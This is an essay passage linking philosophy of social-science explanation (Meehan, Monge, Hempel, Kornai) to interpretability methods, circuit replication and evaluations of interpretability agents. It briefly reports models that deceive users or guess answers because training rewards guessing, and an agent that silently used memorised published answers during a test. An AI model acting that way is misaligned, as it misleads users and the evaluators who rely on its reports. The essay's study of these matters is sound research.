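Meehan's more practical complaint was that social scientists have hardly any laws to use. *On the Possibility of Lawful Explanation in Archaeology* (Salmon, 1990) describes how archaeologists in the 1960s and 1970s tried to follow Hempel by looking for laws that would explain why people took up farming and why civilisations fell. One proposed law was that the heavier an object is, the less likely people are to lose it. The archaeologist Kent Flannery called such findings "Mickey Mouse laws".

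Monge (1972), in *The Study of Human Communication from Three Systems Paradigms*, adopted Meehan's account and added reasons to think that better laws would not be found. A law has to hold everywhere and always, but people communicate by rules that differ between cultures and change over time. The covering-law model also requires every explanation to use the logic of classes (all X are Y), whether or not that logic suits the subject.

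Salmon points out that archaeologists rely on laws all the time. They date wood by the law of radioactive decay and infer a flint tool's use from the physics of abrasion. The dispute was only about laws connecting human behaviour with what it leaves behind. Similarly, the arithmetic inside a neural network is exact and fully known, but researchers lack a law that predicts which algorithm the network will learn.

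### A formal system and its match

A formal system on its own says nothing about the world. It gains empirical content when the analyst ties each of its terms to something observable, using what Meehan called rules of correspondence. Monge quotes the three things he then required:

1. The rules that connect the variables match the relations found in the situation.
2. The event to be explained follows from the system.
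3. Other consequences of the system also match what people observe.

Suppose a hospital's waiting list has stayed at about 600 patients for years. Let L be the length of the list, R the number of patients referred each week and T the number treated. Then

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + R − T.

The rules of correspondence might define R as the number of referral letters that arrive in a week. Suppose the hospital treats 90 patients a week and doctors refer fewer patients when the list is long, so that R = 120 − 0.05L. The list stops changing when R equals 90, which happens at L = 600. The length of the list therefore follows from the system, as the second condition requires.

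It also follows from a different system, in which doctors always refer 90 patients a week and the 600 are left over from an old strike. The manager cannot tell from the past record which system is right, because the list has never been long or short enough to show whether doctors respond to it. But the two systems would behave differently if the hospital started treating 100 patients a week. The list would shrink towards 400 and stay there in the first system, but would disappear after 60 weeks in the second. The manager would have to wait to see the difference, since the predicted lists are 563 and 560 after four weeks, and 414 and 80 after a year.

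So the third condition is the main safeguard against false explanations. Meehan did not expect a perfect match even from a good system. A formal system is closed, meaning that nothing outside it affects its variables, whereas an outside event such as an epidemic can always disturb a real hospital. Monge describes two ways Meehan dealt with this. The analyst can add outside influences to the system as variables, or add a clause stating that other things stay equal. The second is convenient but risky, because the analyst can blame any failure on other things not having stayed equal.

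The referral rule may hold only in this hospital and this decade; it does not have to be a law. Salmon notes that Meehan asked only for regularities of this kind. Meehan also allowed partial explanations. An analyst may explain some of a group's behaviour by its members' status and leave the rest unexplained, whereas Monge takes the covering-law model to demand a complete explanation for a whole class of events. Partial explanation suits research on neural networks, where a circuit nearly always accounts for only part of a behaviour.

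Meehan went further and held that examining other members of a class adds nothing to the explanation of a single event. This is hard to accept, because if doctors at twenty other hospitals also refer fewer patients when waiting lists are long, that is a good reason to believe that doctors at this one do too.

### Why explanation should give control

Meehan cared about explanation because he wanted governments to make better decisions. His article *Znanje, ki je pogoj za samostojno odločanje* (roughly, "the knowledge needed to decide for oneself"), published in Slovenian, treats an action as a choice between possible futures. To choose sensibly, people have to know what each action would bring about.

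Meehan distinguishes predictors from theories, though both consist of variables, a rule connecting them and the conditions under which the rule applies. A predictor generalises a pattern from the past. A theory adds the assumption that changing one variable is necessary or sufficient, or both, for a change in another. Because of this assumption, people can test a theory by experiment and use it to bring about a particular result. Only past records can support a predictor, and Meehan warns that people who act on one may destroy its usefulness. Lucas made a similar point about economic forecasts.

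Monge ranks explanations in the same spirit, calling one strong if it gives reliable control over a large part of the environment and weak if it gives unreliable control over a small part. This is a reasonable test of whether an explanation has got the causes right, but it seems wrong as a definition of explanation, because astronomers can explain an eclipse without being able to prevent one. People can also control things they do not understand, such as when they fix a faulty computer by restarting it. Similarly, researchers can make a model more polite by adding a direction to its activations while knowing very little about how it normally selects words.

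### Objections to Meehan

In the final step of the procedure, if the formal system does not fit the world, the analyst adjusts it until it does. Monge approves of this step and calls it self-correction, but it can also be described as after-the-fact fitting. The hospital example shows how easily this happens. Suppose that after the change the list settles at 500, so that both systems were wrong. The analyst can make the first one fit by changing the referral rule to R = 150 − 0.1L, which gives 90 referrals when the list is 600 and 100 when it is 500. But a straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can be made to fit any two such observations. The new rule gains support only if it passes another test, for example by correctly predicting a list of 400 when the hospital treats 110 patients a week.

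It is also doubtful that Meehan managed without laws. The referral rule can predict what would happen if the hospital treated more patients only if it holds in circumstances that have not yet occurred, and a summary of past referrals would not justify assuming that it does. The rule therefore has to behave like a law within this hospital, as Meehan more or less concedes in his article's causal assumption. He gave up only the demand that the rule hold everywhere, but that still makes studying people considerably easier.

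Monge thought that several systems could explain the same event and that analysts should choose between them according to their purpose. Choosing this way is harmless when the systems describe the same facts in more or less detail. It doesn't help with the two original hospital systems, because they contradict each other about what doctors do, and what doctors do doesn't depend on the manager's purposes.

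Even Monge considered the system paradigm slightly less powerful than the covering-law model, which he recommended to anyone who could meet its requirements. In archaeology, *Laws, Systems, and Research Designs* (1972) presented Meehan's account as an alternative to Hempel's, and warned that a search for laws could leave archaeologists merely supplying historical examples of them. Neither side won the debate, and Salmon reports that, in the archaeologist Robert Dunnell's view, his colleagues lost interest in the question when they saw that philosophers could not agree on it either.

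### Systems, functions and mechanisms

In 2001 the sociologist Charles Tilly compared the main views of explanation in political science. Some scholars doubt that political events can be explained at all. Some look for covering laws, and others explain events by the motives and dispositions of the people involved. A system account explains an event by its place in a set of parts that depend on one another and keep the whole going. Tilly preferred to look for mechanisms, a limited class of events that change relations in much the same way in many settings.

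Tilly uses "system" for something in the world that tends to maintain itself, such as a state or an alliance, while Meehan uses it only for a formal structure, which a situation such as a state may or may not match. One can give a Meehan-style explanation of a mechanism, and most claims about circuits in neural networks are attempts to do so.

Hempel raised a strong objection to what Tilly called system accounts, at least those that appeal to what a part does for the whole. Salmon illustrates it with the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown's work on small societies in which a man is expected to joke with his mother-in-law in a mildly abusive way. Radcliffe-Brown argued that this joking gives tension a harmless outlet and so keeps the society stable. But in another society he studied, men avoid their mothers-in-law altogether, which also keeps the society stable. The need for stability explains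 why there is *some* custom for preventing conflict, but not why that custom is joking.

The objection applies to networks. GPT-2 small must somehow avoid repeating John's name in the indirect object task, but we can't infer from that whether it marks the duplicate, counts names or does something else. To find out, a researcher has to write down one of these algorithms and check it against the network's internal states.

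### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers can do this with a procedure called causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. It came from computer science and the theory of causation, independently of Meehan's work, but it has the same elements as his paradigm: a formal system, rules that tie its variables to something measurable, and a check that the two behave alike.

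Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z.

1. Choose a place in the network that is supposed to hold S, for example a group of neurons in layer three.
2. Choose two inputs, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the first and 9 for the second.
3. Run the algorithm on the first input, but replace S with its value from the second. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
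4. Run the network on the first input, but replace the activations at the chosen place with those from the second input.
5. Check whether the network also answers 12.
6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

This is activation patching with an exact prediction, which makes it far more informative than measuring only whether the answer changes. If the network outputs 6, the swap had no effect. If it outputs 16, the chosen location apparently holds the whole sum of the second input. If it outputs 13, the location seems to hold y + z, which is 12 for the second input and gives 13 when added to the first input's x. A researcher who recorded only that patching had an effect would treat 12, 13 and 16 as the same result.

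Meehan's conditions fit this procedure well. The right answer on ordinary inputs corresponds to his second condition, since both algorithms imply it. The swaps test the first and third, because they show whether the internal quantities are related as they are in the algorithm, in situations that ordinary inputs never produce.

A network may not keep S in a neat group of neurons. It may spread S across a whole layer, in which case swapping any single group would fail even though the hypothesis is true. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the method so that training finds the place. If h is the list of activations in a layer, a rotation R re-expresses it in new coordinates without losing anything, and P selects the few coordinates that are supposed to hold S. The patched activation is

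h_new = R⁻¹[P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base],

where h_base comes from the first input, h_source comes from the second, and I − P selects all the other coordinates. Training adjusts R until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. With a single coordinate, this is the patch along one direction that Makelov and colleagues examined.

In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues used this approach on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. The algorithm that best matched the model had two true-or-false variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit. This algorithm is a sensible way to do the task, and a faithfulness score could not support such a specific claim about how the model does it.

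### When any algorithm will match

In the hospital, a referral is a letter that somebody can count, and the analyst may not redefine "referral" each week to make the system fit. In causal abstraction, training selects the rules of correspondence because they make the algorithm fit. How much this matters depends on how tightly those rules are constrained.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible function, however complicated, in place of the rotation. They proved that under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm can then be matched to any network. The main conditions are that the layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some setting of its activations can produce each possible answer. They also ran the experiment on language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect object task. With flexible enough mappings, the results of the swaps matched the algorithm's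 100% of the time.

For example, imagine a toy network that adds three single-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table. One of its layers stores the input as a code, so (1, 2, 3) becomes 123 and (4, 5, 7) becomes 457. The network never computes x + y or y + z. But a flexible mapping can read 457, compute S = 4 + 5 = 9, and combine this with the 3 at the end of 123. It then writes back a code whose first two digits add up to 9 and whose last digit is 3, such as 183. The network looks up 183 and answers 12, as the first algorithm predicts.

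Another mapping can read 457, compute y + z as 12, and write back 193. The network then outputs 13, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms therefore match the network, but both are false because the mapping did the addition and the network only looked up the result.

Sutter and colleagues concluded that causal abstraction is not enough without assumptions about how networks store information. Researchers usually assume that the storage is linear, which is why the earlier methods allowed only rotations. A rotation cannot turn 457 into 9, so the table would no longer count as an adding machine. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, so a researcher who allows only rotations may miss a real variable. Without any restriction, researchers will find variables that don't exist. Economists would call linearity an identification assumption, and authors who depend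 on it should say so.

Allowing only rotations does not solve the whole problem. In GPT-2 small, each layer's activations form a list of 768 numbers, and a rotation of that list has 768 × 767 / 2, or 294,528, adjustable values. Even a very simple mapping can still be misleading. The misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues found each used only one direction and a linear rule.

Testing the mapping on new inputs catches only mappings that memorised the old ones. The mapping in the toy example would pass this test because it learned a general rule for reading codes. A better check is to train the same kind of mapping, by the same amount, on a network with random weights. If the algorithm matches there too, the mapping must be producing the match. Sutter and colleagues' experiment was in effect such a check, and unrestricted mappings failed it.

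Researchers can also freeze the mapping and test it on a second task. If part of a layer really holds x + y, and the network learned both tasks together, the same part should matter when the network computes whether x + y is greater than z. Swapping S should then change that answer in a predictable way. There is no particular reason to expect this from a mapping built to make one algorithm fit one task. A success would be more informative than a failure, since a network might compute the same sum twice in different places.

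This rule is stricter than Meehan's. He let analysts adjust the formal system until it fitted, but the rules of correspondence stayed fixed because they referred to ordinary things like letters and patients. Researchers who match algorithms to networks can adjust both the algorithm and its mapping to the network, so they need to fix one of them before running the test they will use as evidence.

### Kornai's study of whole societies

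Even a perfect match between an algorithm and one layer would leave most of the network unexplained. Kornai (1998) had a similar worry about economics. In *The System Paradigm*, he describes a tradition of social scientists who studied how a society's politics, economy and ideas affect each other. He includes both Karl Marx and Friedrich Hayek, who agreed about very little but asked the same kind of question. He leaves out Oskar Lange, the economist who had designed a form of market socialism on paper, because Lange never asked what political arrangements would go with it or why managers would follow its rules.

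Researchers in this tradition study lasting institutions more than events, and they count incentives, moral norms and who has access to what information as institutions, along with laws and property rights. They treat people's preferences, which most economists take as given, as largely a product of the system people live in. They also study how whole systems decay and turn into others. They seldom use mathematical models, because a model has to leave out nearly everything, and Kornai admits that their work only half meets the criteria of strict scientific method.

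Kornai's most useful question is which faults are specific to a system. Marx blamed the miseries of capitalism on the system itself, not on cruel mill owners, and Hayek and Ludwig von Mises likewise blamed the failures of socialism on the system rather than on stupid planners. In Kornai's view, every system has faults that people can alleviate but never eliminate, because the system keeps reproducing them.

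Kornai applies this to health care. In much of Europe, treatment is more or less free and officials allocate it. He sees such a system as an island of socialism in a capitalist sea, with the shortages and waiting lists he knew from socialist Hungary. If so, replacing the manager of the hospital that has 600 people on its waiting list would do little good. To find out whether a fault belongs to the system, researchers compare systems. If queues appear wherever care is free and budgets are fixed, whether the managers are good or bad, and don't appear elsewhere, the arrangement is the likely cause. Such comparisons are difficult because countries differ in many ways at once, and Kornai accepts that most are qualitative.

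The end of communism in Eastern Europe was a major test of this approach, and Kornai calls it a laboratory. He thought that the Western economists who came to give advice but stuck to their usual models had little influence. The others realised that they could not study prices, for example, while assuming that politics would not change. He wanted students to ask "what I must not abstract away" as well as what they could safely ignore.

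Kornai lists prediction, explanation and help with practical decisions as separate tests that a paradigm has to pass. He admits that the system paradigm has limited predictive power and that its practitioners, like those of other paradigms, are often badly wrong. But he holds that nothing else can replace its explanatory power when countries change from one system to another, so poor prediction alone is not enough reason to reject it.

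That defence is partly convincing. Countries rarely change systems, and somebody who understands why a regime is weak may still be unable to predict the year it will fall. Kornai adds that those who expected socialism to give way to capitalism were proved right. His evidence for explanatory power is weaker. It is that everyone who studied the transition used concepts such as "command economy" and "market economy", but people can share a vocabulary and still be wrong about the causes. If a paradigm isn't expected to make predictions, there must be some other way to show that it is wrong. Kornai's comparisons could provide one if researchers said beforehand what they expected to find. In 2016 he also classified the formerly socialist countries as democracies, autocracies or dictatorships, which makes such comparisons more definite.

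### Whether the parts explain the whole

People who study AI have also argued about parts and wholes, independently of Kornai. In 2024 the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that much research on explaining AI divides a system into small problems and never shows how the trained system works as a whole. They thought society needs this larger understanding to judge whether a system is safe. They recommended mechanistic interpretability, as long as researchers coordinate their methods as biologists do and study how the whole system is organised.

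Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, an online magazine. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that people should not expect to reduce one to a list of mechanisms short enough for a person to understand. They thought years of searching for such mechanisms had produced little of practical use. They recommended looking instead for patterns across the whole network that correspond to things like honesty, and studying how those patterns affect behaviour.

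Research on the indirect object circuit gives this criticism some support. The task and the model are both small, yet the list of 26 heads did not account for most of the model's mistakes, many of which depended on an object that the original algorithm ignored. A full account of a large model built from thousands of such circuits might have gaps everywhere, which would matter most where circuits interact.

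But starting from the top still leaves the problems of evidence. A claim to have found a pattern for honesty is a claim about the model's internals, and it needs the same tests as a claim about an attention head. The pattern may track sentences that only sound honest, or patching it may work by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use. Meteorologists are also a poor example of people who do without parts, because they forecast the weather by dividing the atmosphere into small boxes and applying physical laws to each. But they don't expect to understand the result by reading through the boxes, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

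Hempel's objection about the mother-in-law suggests how the two approaches fit together. An account of the whole can explain why a network needs some mechanism for a job, and an account of the parts can show which mechanism it has. Neither account can be derived from the other. A company needs an account of the whole to know whether its next model will also deceive users, because that model will have different attention heads. It needs an account of the parts to find and remove the deception in its current model.

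Kornai's question about system-specific faults carries over rather well to language models. Suppose a model invents answers when it does not know them, and a researcher finds and ablates a few heads that make it answer instead of admitting ignorance. Suppose also that training gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" is worth nothing, so training will favour guessing. The ablation alleviates the fault, but if the developers carry on training with the same scoring, the system will probably reproduce it, because the network can learn to guess by some other route.

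If a wrong answer instead loses half a point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2 points, and a model scores better on average by admitting ignorance whenever its chance of being right is below one in three. Researchers could train small networks under both rules, with the same data and design, and see which ones guess. This is Kornai's comparison of systems with only the scoring rule changed, a degree of control he could never have over countries. The outcome is also easy to predict, so the approach does not need the exemption from prediction that Kornai wanted for it.

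The history of the whole system also affects what a researcher may say about a single part. Salmon favours the philosopher Larry Wright's definition of a function, under which Z is the function of X if X's presence results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. Someone may use sewing shears as a murder weapon, but that is not their function, because nobody made them or put them in the sewing basket for that purpose.

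An ablation establishes only the first half of this, that the part has a certain effect. Whether the backup name movers in GPT-2 small function as backups also depends on why training preserved them. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. If training preserved these heads because they stood in for parts that were switched off, then that is their function, and "backup" is the right name. If they developed for some other purpose and copy names only when an experimenter interferes, they are more like the shears. No experiment on the finished network can settle this, but a researcher could train one set of networks with the random switching and one without, then count the backups in each.

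## Choosing cases and replicating results

If we train two sets of networks and count the backup heads in each, the results apply to other networks only if the ones we trained resemble them. Most circuit research covers one model and one behaviour, and researchers often choose both because they expect to find a circuit. Social scientists have rules for choosing cases because a bad choice can produce a convincing but false explanation, even when the researcher describes every case correctly.

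### Studying only the successes

Several influential studies tried to explain why a few developing countries had grown so fast. They usually looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all five governments had kept workers under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that such studies show what fast-growing countries have in common, but not whether slow-growing countries have it too. Political scientists call choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain "selecting on the dependent variable".

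Geddes scored countries' repression of labor from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions banned or fully controlled, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries. Among all developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Specialists had studied East Asia because they knew it, but average growth there was 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region was much the same as choosing successes. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory that repressing labor helps growth, since a comparison of two variables ignores everything else that affects growth.

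King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, describe a milder form of the problem. A business student wants to know how much each accounting course adds to a graduate's starting salary. The true figure is about $10,000, but the student looks only at graduates who earn at least $100,000 and gets about $5,000. The estimate shrinks because graduates with few accounting courses get into the sample only if something else raised their pay. Such selection tends to make a cause look weaker than it is, so a researcher who can't get a better sample can at least say that the estimate is probably too small.

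*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers should worry about this bias even if they don't care whether their findings generalise, because it can also distort findings about the cases they chose. The student's $5,000 estimate, for example, is wrong even for the well-paid graduates.

Case selection is less of a problem when researchers ablate an attention head, because they can compare the ablated model with the intact one. Choosing an easy behaviour doesn't undermine the finding that the head matters for that behaviour, but it does undermine general conclusions. If researchers mostly publish the behaviours for which they found a small, tidy circuit, their papers can't show that language models usually work through such circuits.

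### Behaviours that suit the method

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) say in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that they chose their four tasks because the tasks were "simple and feasible" even for small models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six published circuits whose discoverers had described what each part does. Four of the six came from versions of GPT-2. There are good practical reasons to choose small models and familiar tasks. Small models take less compute to study, familiar tasks make results comparable, and researchers can't find out how a model does something it cannot do.

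Researchers could choose cases more fairly by listing 200 behaviours that a model performs with varying success, drawing 20 at random, and searching for a circuit for each with the same method. If they found a tidy circuit for six, they could estimate that roughly 30% of the behaviours on the whole list have one. Hand-picked successes can't provide that estimate, however many there are. Lan and colleagues similarly recommend guarding against cherry-picking by evaluating claims on random or complete sets of data and reporting the negative cases.

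New cases are not always available, so King and colleagues also advise researchers to work out what else would be true if their theory were right, and to check as many of these implications as they can. They imagine a scholar who has studied Poland and Czechoslovakia in depth and suspects that mass movements against communist governments arose where the regimes were lenient. A little reading would turn up a counterexample in Hungary, which had the most lenient government in the region and no such movement. The scholar can also test the theory within Poland and Czechoslovakia. If repression held the movements back, the movements should have done worse in cities where the secret police were more zealous.

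Similarly, an attention head whose job really is copying names should also copy them in a list of guests or a line of dialogue.

### Prompts, seeds, sizes and families

A claim about a circuit can cover four kinds of population: inputs, random training seeds, model sizes, and model families from different developers. Authors often don't make clear which they mean, even though a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

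The choice of inputs can affect what researchers conclude about a model's internals. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, Tigges and colleagues had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may be fair for the sentences in the original task, but it is misleading as a general description of the head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result by Franco and colleagues, who found that different sentence templates for the indirect object task led to systematically different circuits in each of three models.

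The choice of random seed can also affect what researchers conclude. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers that differed only in their seeds. Under one cue, a network had to copy a token from the prompt, and under another it had to recite a pairing it had memorised. Seven networks learned both rules. In six, copying depended on attention heads and the memorised pairings on MLPs, but the seventh did not show this pattern. A researcher who had trained only that one might have drawn a different conclusion about how such networks are organised.

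### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues built those tiny networks to check the methods of a larger study of whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. In the larger study, they used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a simple copying task. The model receives five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to supply the target.

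The team varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a control that mixed them, and drew three fresh samples of words for each. They then searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection between two components if doing so hardly changes the output. Five models, five conditions and three samples per condition gave 75 circuits.

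In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average 37% of all the connections that appeared in either. Two circuits from the *same* band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search itself. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The team also tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. If connections found in only one band's circuits were specialised for that band, they should help little on other bands. But adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. The team then replaced activations from a sentence of rare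 words with activations from a sentence of common words, and vice versa. In the same four models, the output followed the sentence that supplied the new activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both sentences came from the same band.

These tests can detect a real difference, at least when it is large. In the six tiny networks that kept copying and memorising separate, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

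In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being somewhat larger. That is plausible, but the circuits as found were not interchangeable. The band-specific connections also had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. The team suspects that the ablation method caused this advantage, because it disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero. However, zeroing left the three largest models near chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. When the team used average activations instead, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, which was not statistically significant but leaves a little specialisation possible.

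A replication using subject-verb agreement ("the keys… are") produced largely the same results. Circuits overlapped only partly, and their band-specific connections transferred at 94 to 99%. But the difference between rare-word and common-word circuits did not replicate, and in four of the five models it was reversed.

The study also shows how a lenient test can make a replication succeed. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections shared by all conditions, this raised accuracy in the largest model by 85 percentage points, so two teams using this test could confirm each other's circuits without learning much about either.

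### Naming parts and naming an algorithm

Tigges and colleagues had found a similar pattern over time. They searched for circuits at saved checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model kept doing the task well.

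The team then tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads doing each job and measured how much of the model's performance passed through them. The share stayed above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer and was generally above 50% for the earlier steps, with no sharp changes. The same algorithm also appeared in the larger models, although the circuit in Pythia-160m lacked the duplicate token heads found in the others. The researchers looked for an algorithm they already had in mind, so they could have missed a second one at work in the remaining share. They also warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, and that all their models came from one family.

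Whether a finding replicates therefore depends on what it is about. The claim "this head copies the name" was true of Pythia-160m after 20 billion training tokens but false after 40 billion, while "the model discards the repeated name and copies the one that is left" was true at both points. In the copying study, claims about single connections often failed to replicate in a second search of the same model, but claims about some heads replicated much more often. In the largest model, all 25 heads that showed the classic induction pattern belonged to the part shared by every condition.

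Claims about algorithms may replicate partly because they are less specific, so their replication alone is not a reason for researchers to make only such claims. Any model that supplies the right name must avoid the repeated one, so finding that every model does this comes close to restating the task. More detailed claims are more likely to fail to replicate. In GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress repeated words push against the right answer. In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found that such heads help, because they make the wrong name less likely. Only the less specific claim, that the circuit includes heads that suppress repeated words, holds in both families.

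King and colleagues, like Green and Shapiro, object to restricting a theory merely to protect it from results that contradict it, unless researchers test the restricted version on new data. But they let researchers extend a theory to more cases after seeing the data, because that gives it more chances to fail. Changing "these heads" to "some heads" resembles a permitted extension in that the claim covers more models, but it also rules out less in each model. The new version should therefore have to pass a test that it could fail.

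### Same data, different answers

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), the organisers gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries. Each team tested whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and differences in the teams' methods explained very little of the variation. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research reforms, stresses that the teams had every reason to be accurate and nothing to gain from a particular answer. It also describes an earlier study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the scans the same way.

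Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that Breznau and colleagues had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data included two measures of immigration, or four counting alternative sources, and six measures of support, covering areas as different as pensions and housing. Immigration might affect support in one area and not another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had recreated a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, and had not been looking for the best test. Both points are fair. If a hypothesis is loose enough to allow a dozen different tests, disagreement among the teams partly measures how loose it is.

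For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per published study. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, but the project used a strict criterion, counting a result as the same only if it was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

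The dispute over permutation networks was a small, accidental version of such a study. A deliberate one would be fairly cheap to run. Organisers could give 50 teams the weights of GPT-2 small and ask whether a certain head copies names. To address Engzell's objection, they could ask half the teams that question and give the other half a precise version, with the prompts and the measure of copying fixed. If the second group agreed much more than the first, the disagreement would be mostly due to the wording of the claim; otherwise, it would be due to the methods.

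### Checking the code as well as the paper

All these analysts started from the data, but reviewers of AI papers usually see only the written account. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that also reads and runs the code. Its checklist covers whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run gives the same numbers, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

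The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating published work and half by pursuing open questions, and people had written the other ten. Three human experts used the same checklist as MechEvalAgent, taking an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 more they missed. It agreed with the experts on over 80% of judgements. Versions that could not run the code, or saw only the report, agreed about 45% of the time.

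In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's scores and the model's. When MechEvalAgent reran the experiment, it found a correlation of 0.72. The original agent had used only some of the examples and had not explained why. Leaving out the others happened to make the result look worse, but nobody could have spotted the omission from the written account.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure of reproducibility. AI agents did most of the projects, and a single failed item in any of three runs counted as a failure, so this figure isn't an estimate for published research. Many failures were mundane, such as a missing software package. The experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them checked each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

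### Why a published circuit makes a poor exam

Haklay and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which people check an AI interpreter's work. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does, using prompts and experiments it could design itself. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether its answers matched the published descriptions. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

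The paper gives several reasons not to trust this kind of test. The published answer may be wrong or incomplete, as with the "previous-token" head, so a careful agent can lose marks for being right. The test also ignores how an agent reached its answer, so the agent got no credit for often testing its ideas on new kinds of sentence, which the simpler system could not do.

The most serious problem is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked about the indirect object circuit without providing any results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what they do. It never mentioned this knowledge during the test, and its explanations mostly used different words from the original paper. For another circuit, it could guess roughly the right algorithm from the task alone.

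To see how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially only when the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The drop shows that Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. But the experiment can't distinguish whether its performance held steady at lower levels of noise because of memory or because of skill at reading noisy data.

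Another proposed test needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping should put easily swapped heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The published groupings did better than chance, but a score near zero means that heads were hardly more interchangeable with their own group than with the nearest other group. Either the published groups are loose or the measure is crude. The measure also can't detect a group that has the right members but the wrong description.

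A better exam would use a circuit that nobody has described, in a new or compiled network that the examiners keep private until the test is over.

### Reviewing after publication

Haklay and colleagues found that an attention head matched its label only 42% of the time, but they published the correction in a paper about something else, so readers of the original study would probably never see it. Lan and colleagues observe that much criticism of this kind, along with failed replications and partial results, ends up in chat servers and social media threads, where it is hard to find and may be deleted.

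Lan and colleagues' public platform would gather such material and attach it to the claims it concerns. It would also record which claims depend on which others. If one paper shows that a head attends to the previous token, and three later papers build circuits on that finding, a correction to the first would flag the later three. Reviewers could turn recurring lessons into written, revisable guidelines. Lan and colleagues want these to set only minimum requirements, because passing a checklist can give a false impression of rigour.

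The proposal addresses a weakness of peer review, which ends just when other people start using a result. But Lan and colleagues haven't tested it, and they admit the platform would be much less useful without active contributors. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Systems like MechEvalAgent could do some of the routine checking, leaving people to argue about whether a label is fair.

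### Copies, closed weights and retired models

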